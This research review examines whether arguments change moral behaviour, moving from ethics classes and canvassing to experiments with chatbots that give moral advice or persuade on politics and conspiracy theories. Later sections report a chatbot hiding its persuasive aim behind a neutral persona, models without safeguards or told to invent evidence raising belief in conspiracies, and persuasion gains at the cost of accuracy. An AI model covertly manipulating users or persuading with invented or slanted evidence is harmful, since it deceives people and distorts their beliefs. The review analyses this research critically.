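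Longer studies are often less encouraging. In *The “Eat Less Meat” one-month challenge*, French students who pledged to cut back ate less meat than a control group during the challenge. Three months later, both groups had reduced their meat-eating by the same amount since the start. *Long-Run Effects of Behavioral Interventions* describes a 14-month experiment in which informational and supportive newsletters did not detectably reduce meat-eating on average.

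The effects in the Californian experiments look larger than Green and colleagues' average partly because they are reported in percentage points rather than standard deviations. At Riverside in 2017, the share of all purchases containing meat fell from 28.1% to 24.8% among students who studied the topic. Each purchase either contains meat or doesn't, so the standard deviation is √(0.28 × 0.72), or about 45 percentage points. The fall of 3.3 points is therefore about 0.07 standard deviations, the same as Green and colleagues' uncorrected average. By the same method, the 5.6-point effect at Occidental is about 0.12. Dividing by the spread between people's average habits, which is usually narrower than the spread between purchases, would give somewhat larger figures.

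The difference in units explains only part of the gap, since the averages for animal-welfare appeals and after correction for publication bias are lower still. The type of intervention could plausibly explain the rest. More than half of the 112 interventions used educational materials, a category that includes leaflets and booklets, and their average effect was 0.01. A leaflet is a much weaker intervention than an hour with a teacher and twenty classmates. University students in southern California may also be unusually open to eating less meat, and they choose from a menu several times a week, often with a vegetarian option available. Green and colleagues included the Occidental trial in their analysis, but not the Riverside experiments.

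The Riverside and Occidental results are best read as evidence that a class can slightly change what students eat under favourable conditions. They don't show that most attempts at persuasion will change behaviour. Small effects can still matter. Schwitzgebel and colleagues cite an estimate that if everyone in the United States ate 3% less meat, farms there would raise and kill 256 million fewer land animals a year.

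### Argument and emotion in charitable giving

The charity students at Riverside served as a control group. After reading Singer's case against luxuries, they were less likely than the meat students to say that they planned to avoid spending large amounts on them (d = 0.25). They may have resented the criticism. Or Singer's examples, which include spending $200 a month on restaurant meals, may have led them to interpret "luxuries" more broadly and realise how much they would have to give up.

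Other experiments have asked people for money immediately after they read an argument. In *Comparing the effect of rational and emotional appeals on donation behavior*, Lindauer and colleagues (2020) gave some participants Singer's best-known argument, that if you would ruin your clothes to save a child drowning in a shallow pond, you should also give up something of similar value to save a child far away. The researchers added that our stronger concern for people nearby may have evolved because our ancestors could not help distant strangers. Other participants saw a picture of a single child in need, a method charities have used for decades.

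Both appeals increased donations, and the difference between them was not statistically significant. Combining them worked no better than either alone, although the researchers had expected it to. This is some of the best evidence that a philosophical argument can get people to donate money.

Schwitzgebel, McVey and May (2022) had less success with argument in *Engaging charitable giving*. In four experiments, people read philosophical arguments for giving, a story about a child helped by donations, both together, or an unrelated or neutral text. The story increased giving, with or without the argument, but argument alone did not reliably do so.

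Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman then held a contest to find an argument that would increase giving. Each test subject had a one in ten chance of winning $10 and decided in advance how much of it to give away. The winning entry, by Singer and Lindauer, was about trachoma, an infection that can slowly blind children but is cheap to treat. Singer and Lindauer argued that most parents would pay $25,000 to save their own child's sight if they could afford it, and that a stranger's child surely matters at least a thousandth as much, so it is worth paying $25 to save that child's sight. People who read this gave about $4 of the $10 on average, compared with about $2.60 in the control group.

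The trachoma argument is a real argument with a premise that readers could dispute, the figure of one in a thousand, but it also makes parents imagine their own child going blind. The pond argument describes a drowning child, and Rachels's second step describes animals in pain. Researchers can compare a text that contains an argument with one that doesn't, but they can't easily remove the emotion from an argument about suffering, because the suffering is often the argument's main reason.

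All of these donations were small, and people made them within minutes of reading. Singer argues that people should give much more, year after year, so a participant who gives away $4 of a possible $10 bonus has not fully accepted his argument.

### Deep canvassing

Campaigners have developed a method called deep canvassing, which relies much less on argument. A canvasser knocks on a voter's door, asks what they think about an issue and listens without criticising the answer. If the subject is discrimination against transgender people, the canvasser might ask about a time when the voter was judged for being different, and share an experience of their own. The voter then considers whether their own experience helps them understand what transgender people face.

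In 2015 *Science* retracted a study that had reported large and lasting effects from canvassing about same-sex marriage, after David Broockman, Joshua Kalla and a colleague found irregularities in its data. Broockman and Kalla then ran their own experiment, published as *Durably reducing transphobia* (2016). In South Florida, 56 canvassers spoke with 501 voters, either about transgender people for about ten minutes or about recycling.

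The conversations reduced prejudice against transgender people, and the drop was larger than the fall in Americans' average prejudice against gay people between 1998 and 2012. The effect lasted at least three months. Support for a law against discrimination also rose, and the increase persisted after voters heard opposing arguments. Canvassers who were not transgender were effective too.

Later tests found smaller effects and compared the method directly with argument. In *Reducing Exclusionary Attitudes through Interpersonal Conversation* (2020), Kalla and Broockman reported three field experiments with 6,869 voters on attitudes to unauthorised immigrants and transgender people. In the first, about immigration, some canvassers used only arguments, while others added a nonjudgmental exchange of personal stories to the same conversation. Arguments alone had no detectable effect. The conversations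 with stories changed attitudes for at least four months (d = 0.08).

That effect is about as small as the average in the research on meat, and the change was in attitudes, which are usually easier to change than diets. Still, people have often heard the arguments about immigration and have replies ready, while a canvasser's story about a friend is new to them. In a later paper, Kalla and Broockman found the most consistent support for this part of the method, in which voters hear about the experiences of someone from the group in question.

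A story of this kind can also give someone a reason to change their view. A voter who believes that nobody really suffers from anti-immigrant laws learns something relevant by hearing about a person who did. But a canvasser chooses which story to tell, and a moving story can persuade people whether or not it is typical.

### The behaviour of ethics professors

Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust spent years comparing ethics professors with other professors and found that the ethicists behaved no better overall. They examined, among other things, whether professors gave to charity, donated blood, answered students' emails, kept in touch with their mothers and stole library books. If thinking about moral arguments made people behave better, ethicists should be among the best-behaved people in a university.

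Meat is the clearest case because ethicists' stated views on it differ so much from their colleagues'. In Schwitzgebel and Rust's 2014 survey of American professors, 60% of ethicists rated regularly eating the meat of mammals as morally bad, compared with 45% of other philosophers and 19% of professors outside philosophy. Yet 37% of the ethicists said they had eaten such meat at their last evening meal, compared with 33% of the other philosophers and 45% of the professors outside philosophy. The 8-point gap between ethicists and professors outside philosophy was too small to distinguish from chance.

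In *The moral behavior of ethics professors* (2019), Schönegger and Wagner repeated the survey with 417 professors in German-speaking countries. Ethicists again behaved no better on most questions, but they held stricter views about eating meat than other professors and reported eating less of it. So the gap between belief and action on meat varies from place to place, and it may depend on how easy or normal it is to be a vegetarian.

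These surveys compare people who chose different careers, so they can't establish how studying ethics affects behaviour. People who worry about their own conduct may be drawn to the subject, and might have behaved worse without it. The class experiments are better evidence of the effect of studying ethics, and they found a change. *Do ethics classes influence student behavior?* offers two ways to reconcile the results. Professors may have made whatever changes philosophy would inspire while they were undergraduates, and now be settled in their habits. Or people may behave much as their peers do. An ethicist whose colleagues eat meat would then eat it too, while a class can change what students think their fellow students find acceptable.

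There is some evidence that peers influenced students in the 2019 experiment. The share of students who pledged to avoid factory-farmed meat for a day ranged from 5% in one discussion group to 79% in another. One teaching assistant reported that a student stood up and announced they would pledge, which seemed to encourage others.

May and Kumar think weakness of will, like that of a smoker who wants to quit, explains only part of the gap. They think many people who know the argument against factory-farmed meat aren't fully convinced by it. Someone may find the argument compelling in class and then, over the following weeks, think of reasons it doesn't apply to them. Rachels suspected that people resist arguments for doing things they don't want to do, and that they rarely respond to a moral appeal unless they see others responding too. The Riverside students read Rachels's argument for a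 class and then discussed it with about twenty other people, whereas someone who reads it in a chatbot's reply will usually be alone.

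## Experiments in which an AI gives moral advice or argues a moral case

*ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2023) reports one of the earliest experiments on moral advice from a chatbot. The experiment used answers that ChatGPT gave in December 2022, two weeks after its release. The researchers asked it in several wordings whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five, and it argued for the sacrifice in some answers and against it in others.

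The researchers then showed people one of these answers and asked them about the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone sacrifices one person. In the "bridge" version, the only way to stop the trolley is to push a large stranger off a bridge into its path. Most people say this would be wrong. Among participants who knew the advice came from ChatGPT, 63% of those who read an answer in favour of the sacrifice approved of pushing the stranger, compared with 25% of those who read one against it. Yet 80% of all participants said they would have reached the same judgment without the advice.

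Krügel and colleagues analysed only the 767 people, out of 1,851, who could correctly say afterwards who had advised them and what the advice was. The effect on less attentive readers could be smaller. Everyone received one of two opposing kinds of advice, so the gap between 63% and 25% combines the effects of both.

The result is now mostly of historical interest, because ChatGPT soon learned to recognise the trolley problem and stopped taking sides on it. But Krügel and colleagues warned that everyday dilemmas are more varied and subtle, and that a chatbot may not recognise them as moral questions.

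### Selling a laptop to your uncle

Landes and colleagues ran three experiments on everyday dilemmas with British adults. In one dilemma, someone has agreed to sell an old laptop to their uncle for $200, then learns it would sell for $300 online. Participants used a 100-point slider to say what the person should do, with the selfish option at one end and the generous option at the other.

In the first experiment, 189 people judged six such dilemmas after reading four sentences of advice on each. OpenAI's GPT-4o, released in 2024, wrote all of the advice, but the researchers told some participants that it came from Frederick Shields, a philosopher with a PhD. People who read selfish advice gave answers about 13 points more selfish than people who read generous advice. It made no detectable difference whether they thought a philosopher or an AI had written it, although they rated the philosopher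 as more reliable (58 out of 100, against 51 for the AI).

The second experiment tested whether an adviser's track record matters. The 490 participants first judged one dilemma, then tried out a chatbot called AdviceAI, which was really GPT-4o with hidden instructions. It gave useful answers to some participants and useless ones to others. When one participant asked what to do about teammates who weren't pulling their weight, the useless advice included daily interpretive dance and at least three kinds of potted plant. On a scale from −50 to 50, participants rated the useful version's advice at 38 and the useless version's at −33.

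Both groups then saw the same sensible-looking advice about their original dilemma and judged the dilemma again. The bad version's record did not detectably affect how closely people followed the advice.

Landes and colleagues report that answers changed by an average of 18.5 points, counting movement both towards and away from the advice. According to their statistical model, selfish advice moved people about 18 points towards the selfish option, while generous advice moved them only 6 to 11 points towards the generous one. But nobody judged the dilemma twice without advice in between, and people often change their answers to moral dilemmas for no apparent reason, so we can't tell how much of a difference each kind of advice made.

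In the third experiment, 663 people received useful answers from AdviceAI and then a selfish recommendation about their original dilemma. One group got the recommendation with the same reasons as before. Another got it with a neutral restatement of the dilemma instead of reasons. A third got it with absurd reasons, for example that laptops are known to become sentient and might feel underappreciated if sold for only $200.

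| Advice | Average movement towards the selfish option |
|---|---|
| Recommendation with sensible reasons | about 10 points |
| Recommendation with no reasons | 7 points |
| Recommendation with absurd reasons | −7 points |

The absurd reasons backfired, and people became more generous. The difference between sensible reasons and no reasons was too small to distinguish from chance.

### Were people deferring to the AI?

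Because the sensible reasons made no detectable difference, Landes and colleagues conclude that people deferred. They suggest that people check whether advice seems good enough and follow it if they notice nothing wrong.

A second experiment on the bridge dilemma supports them. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2025; since published as *Justification optional*) used two of ChatGPT's old answers, with the argument deleted from some copies so that only the recommendation remained. The table gives the share of the 1,269 participants who thought it right to push the stranger.

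| Supposed adviser | Version of the advice | Advised to push | Advised not to push |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | With argument | 70% | 27% |
| ChatGPT | Without argument | 77% | 23% |
| "A moral advisor" | With argument | 75% | 18% |
| "A moral advisor" | Without argument | 78% | 19% |

The argument made no detectable difference for either adviser. If people are deferring, they seem to defer to a human adviser as readily as to an AI.

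But Landes and colleagues' third experiment could have missed a real effect of reasons. People given sensible reasons moved about 3 points further than people given none, with a margin of error of roughly 4 points either way, based on the published statistics. The reasons might therefore have added nothing or doubled the effect of the recommendation.

The reasons also added little to the advice. The case for selling the laptop online is that it brings in another $100, and the version without reasons already mentioned the higher price, so readers could work out the argument themselves. GPT-4o's longer version added that the money could pay for "future tech upgrades", which few people probably saw as a new moral consideration. A reason that people haven't thought of, such as a fact about how farms keep chickens, might have a much larger effect.

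Krügel and colleagues prefer another explanation, which is that dilemmas are unpleasant and any advice offers an easy way out. They also found that people who followed the advice rated it more plausible when it came from ChatGPT than when the same words came from a moral advisor, even though they thought ChatGPT had less moral authority. The researchers suspect that people follow the advice and then look for a justification. This would explain why an argument adds so little, but neither team measured whether people felt relieved by the advice.

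Deference also seems an odd word for this, since people normally defer to sources they think know better, and here the adviser's record didn't matter. In the second experiment by Landes and colleagues, people followed a chatbot that had just recommended interpretive dance. Its rating rose from −33 to about 1 by the end, so they had partly forgiven it. They seem to have judged each answer as it came, which looks more like going along with a suggestion than trusting a source.

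Some participants may also have moved the slider because they thought the researchers wanted them to, especially since they believed they were helping to test AdviceAI. The absurd reasons would have given them a good excuse not to move it.

Hohnen-Ford, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Can Generative AI help people navigate Radical Moral Disagreements?* that a change in someone's rating doesn't show why it changed. Someone who moves from 7 to 4 on a scale about immigration after talking to an AI may have reconsidered, may be tired of the conversation, or may be deferring to the AI.

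The two experiments that gave participants no reasons show that a recommendation alone is enough to move people's ratings, but not that people ignore good reasons when they get them. Giving participants a new case would better test whether they had understood the reasons. Someone who has understood why a promise to an uncle matters should apply the same reason to a promise to a neighbour, whereas someone who merely went along with the advice would have no such reason to apply.

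### Twenty dilemmas and two moral theories

Most of these participants saw only one or a few pieces of advice. *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of AI advisers with military cadets, suggests that experiments with repeated advice could show whether people eventually take on an adviser's moral outlook.

Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, instructed one version of GPT-4o to reason from moral rules, such as that it is wrong to harm an innocent person (a deontological approach), and another to reason from overall consequences (a utilitarian approach).

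The 124 participants judged 20 dilemmas on their own. A week later they discussed each dilemma with one of the two versions, usually for two or three exchanges, before judging it again. Two weeks after that, they judged all 20 again on their own.

Lyu and colleagues measured the change with process dissociation, which Conway and Gawronski had applied to moral dilemmas in 2013. In an ordinary dilemma, accepting the harm counts as utilitarian and refusing it counts as rule-based, so a person can only score higher on one by scoring lower on the other. But someone might accept the harm because they care a lot about consequences, or because they don't much mind hurting people. Process dissociation separates these two reasons by using a second kind of dilemma.

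- In an *incongruent* dilemma, the harm leads to a better outcome overall, so the two theories disagree. For example, you could break a guard's arm to get the key to a room where five people are suffocating.
- In a *congruent* dilemma, a similar harm does too little good to be worth it, so both theories reject it. The room might contain only the five people's luggage.

The method assumes that consequences settle a person's answer some of the time, with probability U. The rest of the time, the person rejects the harm on principle with probability D. They therefore reject the harm in a share U + (1 − U) × D of congruent dilemmas, but only (1 − U) × D of incongruent ones. Subtracting the second from the first leaves U, which gives two equations:

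U = share of congruent harms rejected − share of incongruent harms rejected

D = share of incongruent harms rejected ÷ (1 − U)

Suppose someone rejects the harm in 8 of 10 congruent dilemmas and 6 of 10 incongruent ones. Their U is 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2, and their D is 0.6 ÷ 0.8 = 0.75. After talking to the utilitarian model, they reject the harm in 9 congruent dilemmas and 3 incongruent ones. Their U rises to 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6, and their D stays at 0.3 ÷ 0.4 = 0.75. They now give more weight to consequences but are as averse to harm as before.

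If they had instead gone from 8 and 6 to 5 and 3, U would have stayed at 0.2 and D would have halved to 0.375. An experiment with only incongruent dilemmas would have recorded the same fall from 6 to 3 in both cases.

Each version of GPT-4o moved people towards its own theory. The scores below are standardised, so 0 is the average across the whole experiment.

| Average score | Before | During the conversations | Two weeks later |
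|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based score, after rule-based model | −0.23 | 0.60 | 0.37 |
| Rule-based score, after utilitarian model | −0.25 | −0.30 | −0.15 |
| Utilitarian score, after rule-based model | −0.18 | −0.34 | −0.33 |
| Utilitarian score, after utilitarian model | −0.24 | 0.60 | 0.44 |

During the conversations, the gap between the two groups had an effect size (Cohen's d) of 0.90 on the rule-based score and 0.98 on the utilitarian score. Two weeks later, the gaps were 0.53 and 0.73. These effects are large for research on moral persuasion, and because people were randomly assigned to a version, the difference between the versions must have caused them. But the experiment had no group that talked to a neutral model or to no model at all, so it can't establish how far either version moved people from the views they would otherwise have held.

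Lyu and colleagues take the lasting gap as a sign that people internalised the arguments. A simpler possibility is that people copied the model's answers and later remembered some of them.

Copying would produce almost exactly the pattern in the table. The person in the example above could get from 8 and 6 to 9 and 3 by copying the utilitarian model's answer to every second dilemma. Someone who copies the utilitarian model at random some of the time will raise their U and leave their D unchanged. Copying the rule-based model, which would reject the harm in both kinds of dilemma, raises D and lowers U a little. Process dissociation was not designed to distinguish a person who has adopted a theory from one who has adopted its answers. It was impossible to check which had happened because the follow-up reused the same 20 dilemmas, and 20 new ones would have helped a great deal.

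### From dilemmas to policies

Lyu and colleagues' second experiment comes closer to such a check, because participants also answered questions about subjects that the models hadn't discussed. It had 274 American participants and a control group that judged the dilemmas without an AI. People who talked to the rule-based model had higher rule-based scores (d = 0.77) and lower utilitarian scores (d = −0.75) than the control group. The utilitarian model raised utilitarian scores (d = 0.67) and had no detectable effect on rule-based ones.

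Participants then imagined that their local government was considering 11 new policies, and rated each from 1 to 7. Lyu and colleagues estimated that the rule-based model reduced agreement with ten of the policies by raising people's rule-based scores. The reductions ranged from 0.22 points for three of the policies, including a ban on most private gun ownership, to 0.52 points for a right to choose abortion. The utilitarian model had no such effect on any policy.

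These estimates are weaker evidence than the effects on the dilemmas. Each one multiplies how much the model raised people's rule-based scores by how strongly those scores correlated with opposition to the policy. Random assignment supports only the first number. A religious upbringing, for example, might give someone both a high rule-based score and a dislike of abortion, without one causing the other. The two groups could even have the same average views on a policy, if the conversations also affected those views in another way that offset this effect.

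The mix of policies is also strange. The rule-based model apparently reduced support for abortion rights, compulsory vaccination, gun restrictions and the torture of terrorists, which few political movements oppose together. Lyu and colleagues' explanation is that people who worry about breaking moral rules would rather leave things alone than vote for a change that might be wrong. That fits, since they presented every policy as new. They could have tested it by asking some people about a new law *against* abortion. If the explanation is right, the rule-based model should have reduced support for that too.

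### Five minutes with a hidden persuader

Teng and colleagues built a chatbot that argued for leniency or strictness without a theory to apply, unlike the models in Lyu and colleagues' experiments. It ran on Doubao 1.5 Pro, a model from the Chinese company ByteDance, and discussed minor wrongs, such as a manager promoting a relative despite her poor performance, with 53 people at the University of Hong Kong. The chatbot argued for leniency if a participant rated the act above the midpoint of a nine-point scale, and for strictness if they rated it below.

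The chatbot's instructions described it as a neutral "ethics dialogue coach" and barred it from revealing which view it was promoting. Its arguments may have been reasonable, but hiding their purpose is closer to manipulation than to open advocacy.

Among people who had heard the case for strictness, the average rating rose from 3.19 to 4.44 after five minutes and was 4.67 two weeks later. The case for leniency had a smaller effect. The average fell from 7.49 to 7.10, as mentioned earlier, and was 6.97 two weeks later.

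Persuasion usually fades, but Teng and colleagues say that these effects strengthened over the two weeks. However, neither of the later changes was statistically distinguishable from zero. The averages include only 26 people, because many never gave a rating low enough for the chatbot to argue for strictness.

The chatbot also always pushed people towards the middle of the scale, so regression to the mean could explain some of the later movement. Teng and colleagues checked for this using scenarios that people hadn't discussed. High ratings of those scenarios also fell over the two weeks, while the ratings that the chatbot had already lowered held steady. The effect of the case for leniency therefore shrank when compared with the undiscussed scenarios.

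The immediate effect is better supported, because ratings of the undiscussed scenarios barely changed in five minutes. But people in the control conversations discussed topics such as whether they preferred cats or dogs. Thinking about a manager's motives for five minutes might make anyone's verdict less extreme, whatever the chatbot argues. A control chatbot that discussed the same manager without taking a side would have separated the effect of the arguments from the effect of thinking about the case.

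The effects on punishment were less consistent. People who heard the case for strictness wanted harsher punishment only at the two-week follow-up, and people who heard the case for leniency showed no detectable change. Teng and colleagues point out that they had instructed the chatbot to change ratings of immorality, not of punishment.

They also infer that participants didn't notice the attempt to influence them, because participants found the persuasive chatbot and the neutral one equally likeable and convincing. That doesn't follow, because people can enjoy talking to someone who is obviously trying to sell them something, and the questionnaire didn't ask whether the chatbot had been trying to change their minds.

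### Conversations about transgender rights

Few people have strong public commitments about managers who promote their relatives, but many Americans have them about transgender rights, a prominent issue in the 2024 election. *Can AI Help Reduce Prejudice?* (Crabtree, Holbein and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on transgender rights conducted that November with 2,877 American adults.

All participants completed a questionnaire about which moral concerns mattered most to them: care, fairness, loyalty, authority or purity. About half then had a conversation of roughly six exchanges with GPT-4o, which had instructions to increase their support for transgender rights by appealing to those concerns. GPT-4o might tell someone who valued authority about the views of medical organisations, and someone who valued loyalty about families who had stood by a transgender relative. The rest had no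 conversation.

The researchers modelled the conversations on deep canvassing, which relies partly on personal stories. GPT-4o has none, so its instructions allowed simulated ones. In one published conversation it referred to "those of us who believe in compassion and fairness". It isn't clear that an AI can say this sincerely, as a human canvasser can.

Immediately afterwards, people who had talked to GPT-4o felt 4 to 5 points warmer towards transgender people on a 100-point scale than those who hadn't. They also agreed more with statements about transgender rights, by about 0.1 standard deviations, and were more willing to do things like sign a petition, by about 0.25 standard deviations. These figures cover several ways of analysing the data.

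In the group that talked to GPT-4o, 12.2% of people left before the end, compared with 1.5% of the control group. If those who left were mostly people who resented being lectured about transgender rights, the ones who stayed would look more supportive even if nobody had changed their mind. The effects remained when Crabtree and colleagues adjusted for participants' earlier answers. Under the most pessimistic assumptions about who left, only the effect on willingness to act remained.

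A week later, none of the effects was reliably different from zero, and Crabtree and colleagues conclude that they had largely faded. This seems right for two of the measures. In their most thorough analysis, the effect on willingness to act fell from 0.23 to 0.04 standard deviations, and the effect on warmth fell from 3.9 points to 1.7. But the effect on agreement was 0.088 at first and 0.087 a week later. The estimate only became less precise, because more than half of the participants hadn't come back. So the conversations may have had a small lasting effect on people's opinions about rights, while the effect on their willingness to act faded.

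Deep canvassing by humans has changed attitudes for three months or more. Crabtree and colleagues didn't compare GPT-4o with human canvassers, so the difference could come from the subject, the year or the participants as much as from the AI.

The experiment also can't establish whether appealing to people's own moral concerns helped, because no group heard generic arguments. GPT-4o was not very good at tailoring its appeals, and in about nine out of ten conversations it relied most heavily on fairness, whatever the participant cared about. People whose concerns it did match warmed more at first, but those who already shared its emphasis on fairness may have been easier to persuade. The researchers adjusted for such differences as well as they could and describe the result as only suggestive.

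### Donations and diets

Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026), in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, measured donations, although very small ones, rather than a questionnaire answer such as willingness to sign a petition. Participants read social media posts for six cancer charities and could keep a $0.10 bonus or give some or all of it to the charities. GPT-4.5, another OpenAI model, wrote half of the posts, and people wrote the rest. Participants did not know which were which.

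In both experiments, with 658 and 642 participants, the AI's posts raised slightly more money than the human ones. In the first, the human writers were students trained in behavioural science. In the second, they were members of the public whom the researchers paid extra for successful posts. Professional fundraisers might have done better.

This result shows who writes a better appeal, but not whether the appeals made people give more. Each participant divided one bonus among six charities, so a good post could have taken money from another charity rather than from the reader, and every participant read posts before deciding. There was also little to disagree about, since all six charities funded cancer research. Caffier and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by White and colleagues that tested more directly whether an AI can increase giving. People donated more after a personalised conversation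 with a chatbot than after a conversation about something unrelated.

*Simulating Persuasive Dialogues on Meat Reduction with Generative Agents* (2025) used language models in place of human participants. One model tried to persuade another, which played either an easy or a difficult listener. The difficult listener's stated intention to eat less meat fell at first, then began to rise after about three rounds of conversation. This might be a useful way to choose arguments to test on people, but it doesn't measure what anyone eats. A chatbot version of the Riverside experiments, with restaurant receipts from before and after the conversations, would give much better evidence of whether an AI can change what people eat.

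### Older models with instructions to persuade

Landes, Lyu and Crabtree and their colleagues used GPT-4o to do the persuading in their experiments, and developers have since released much stronger models. The effects they found may be a minimum for what current models could do in long conversations, in which a user raises objections and the model has to answer them. But if people go along with a recommendation whether or not it comes with reasons, a model that is better at giving reasons won't have much of an advantage.

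Apart from ChatGPT in 2022, the models also took a side because researchers told them to. The experiments therefore measure how an AI can affect people's moral judgments when someone wants it to. How often chatbots affect moral judgments in ordinary use depends on whether they take sides at all, and the side they take can change. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* found that ChatGPT's advice on two famous dilemmas became more utilitarian from one version to the next. People who follow a chatbot's recommendations could end up following different ones after an update, whether or not the company intended the change.

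## Experiments on AI persuasion about politics and conspiracy theories, and how the effects compare

Most experiments on AI moral advice had a few hundred participants and compared only one or two ways of persuading them. Studies on politics and conspiracy theories are larger and give a better idea of what makes an AI persuasive. Many of them build on *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024).

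Psychologists had often explained belief in conspiracy theories by the psychological needs it meets, such as a need for certainty or control. If so, evidence shouldn't change believers' minds. Costello and colleagues suspected instead that earlier corrections had been too general. Committed believers often know a lot of supposed evidence for their theory, and a standard leaflet won't address the specific claims that convinced them.

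American participants described a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it, then rated their belief from 0 to 100. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo then either argued against the theory or discussed an unrelated topic over three rounds of conversation, which took about eight minutes. Everyone knew they were talking to an AI.

In the first experiment, belief fell by 16.8 points more in the group that discussed their theory than in the control group. In the second, the difference was 12.3 points. These are reductions of about a fifth. Two months after the first experiment, the effect had not measurably shrunk. Belief fell by about 6 points even among people who called the theory extremely important to their worldview.

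*Science*, which published the study, later issued an expression of concern. Phelan explains in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that the researchers had applied their screening rules inconsistently and that a coding error had added stray rows to the public data. Costello and colleagues released corrected data in September 2026, covering 748 people in the first experiment and 1,346 in the second. The average reduction is still about 20%. According to Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, the political scientist Brendan Nyhan and his students have reproduced the result in two experiments of their own.

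### Why the conversations worked

In *Just the facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2025), the same three researchers then tested eight versions of the conversation on 1,297 people. The effect persisted when the AI said it aimed to change people's minds, and when it offered information without otherwise trying to persuade. It disappeared only when the AI had to persuade people without presenting any counterevidence. So an AI that only informs people can change their beliefs as much as one that tries to persuade them.

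Another possible explanation is that people doubt a belief once they think about it. In an experiment that Brewminate describes, belief in conspiracy theories softened after people reflected on it, with or without a chatbot. But Costello and colleagues' control groups also wrote down the theory they believed and their evidence for it, and their belief fell by only 1% to 3%.

Believing that the persuader is an AI doesn't seem to make people easier to persuade. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, told some of their 955 participants that they were talking to an AI and others that they were talking to an expert, and found that this made no difference. Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, found that the AI label made the chatbot less persuasive. Compared with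 a control group, belief in COVID-19 conspiracies fell by 7.9 points among people who knew they were debating an AI, and by 13.8 points among people who thought they were debating a human. But the researchers excluded 87 people who doubted that their partner was human, and those people may have been harder to persuade in general.

A reputation for taking sides may also weaken an AI's influence. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (2026) found that when people saw a model as politically biased, they rated it as less persuasive (d = −0.31) and were less willing to have an AI challenge their opinions again. If the same is true of moral bias, a chatbot known for arguing against eating meat might be less able to correct a user's mistake about vaccines.

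### Persuading people of falsehoods

The same method can also increase belief in conspiracy theories. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) studied 3,996 Americans, who each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. In the first experiment, a version of GPT-4o without its safeguards argued either for or against the theory. Belief rose by 13.6 points when it argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against. The standard version, with its safeguards, was about as effective in both directions.

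People also rated the AI that argued for the conspiracy as more informative and less adversarial than the one that argued against it. They had picked theories they half believed, so the AI that argued against the theory was challenging them.

The researchers then told GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments. It still reduced belief by 11 points when arguing against a theory, but raised it by only 4.6 when arguing for one. In about 15% of the conversations in which it was supposed to promote a theory, it didn't, and often argued against the theory instead. When it did comply, it could still mislead people with true but carefully chosen facts.

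The last experiment used four newer models and gave them explicit permission to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 each raised belief in the conspiracy theories by 16 to 23 points. GPT-5.2 mostly refused to promote the theories or argued against them, and belief fell by 14 points. How a developer trains a model can therefore matter a great deal. Users usually can't check a dozen factual claims mid-conversation, so being convinced by an AI is poor evidence that it is right.

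One finding was more encouraging. After an AI corrected the false claims, people believed the theory less than they had at the start.

### What makes an AI more persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) is the largest of these studies. Across three experiments, 76,977 British adults each talked with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. The model argued for a set position, and participants rated their agreement with it from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. They could stop after two exchanges and still be paid, but the average conversation lasted seven exchanges, or nine minutes.

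Conversations moved people an average of 9.4 points towards the model's position, compared with a control group. The researchers varied several features of the AI to find out which mattered. The table gives, in points, the effect without each feature and how much the feature added. It draws on the baselines in the published version by Hackenburg and colleagues.

| Feature | Effect without it | Added effect |
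|---|---|---|
| Conversation instead of a 200-word message | 6.1 to 6.9 | 2.9 to 3.6 |
| Instruction to use facts and evidence | 8.3 | 2.3 |
| Choosing the most persuasive reply, open models | 7.3 | 2.3 |
| Choosing the most persuasive reply, companies' own models | 9.8 | 0.6 |
| Ten times more computing power in training (estimate) | 10.6 | 1.6 |
| Personalisation | 8.5 | 0.4 |

The researchers trained a second model on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how far a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and used the one predicted to be most persuasive. With this method, a small model that can run on a laptop became about as persuasive as a version of GPT-4o from August 2024. A simpler method, training models to imitate 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations, made no detectable difference.

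OpenAI's own training affected persuasiveness more than model size did. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, though the two were about the same size. OpenAI could therefore make its chatbot considerably more persuasive with an update, perhaps without meaning to.

Each model also received one of eight instructions about how to argue. Instructing the model to give facts and evidence worked best, with an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a basic instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Deep canvassing and moral reframing (arguing for a position by appealing to the listener's own moral values) both did worse than the basic instruction. GPT-4o used both methods in Crabtree and colleagues' experiment on transgender rights, which may help explain why the effects there were small.

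Facts seem to explain much of the variation in persuasiveness. Across the eight instructions, each additional factual claim in a conversation was associated with 0.3 more points of persuasion. The researchers assigned the instructions at random, so we can be confident that asking for facts makes a model more persuasive. We can be less sure that the number of claims is the cause, because a model that gives more facts may also sound more confident or write longer replies.

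### The cost in accuracy

Hackenburg and colleagues checked 466,769 of the models' claims and rated 81% of them accurate. They mostly used another AI for this, and its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers. But the most persuasive versions were accurate less often. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions.

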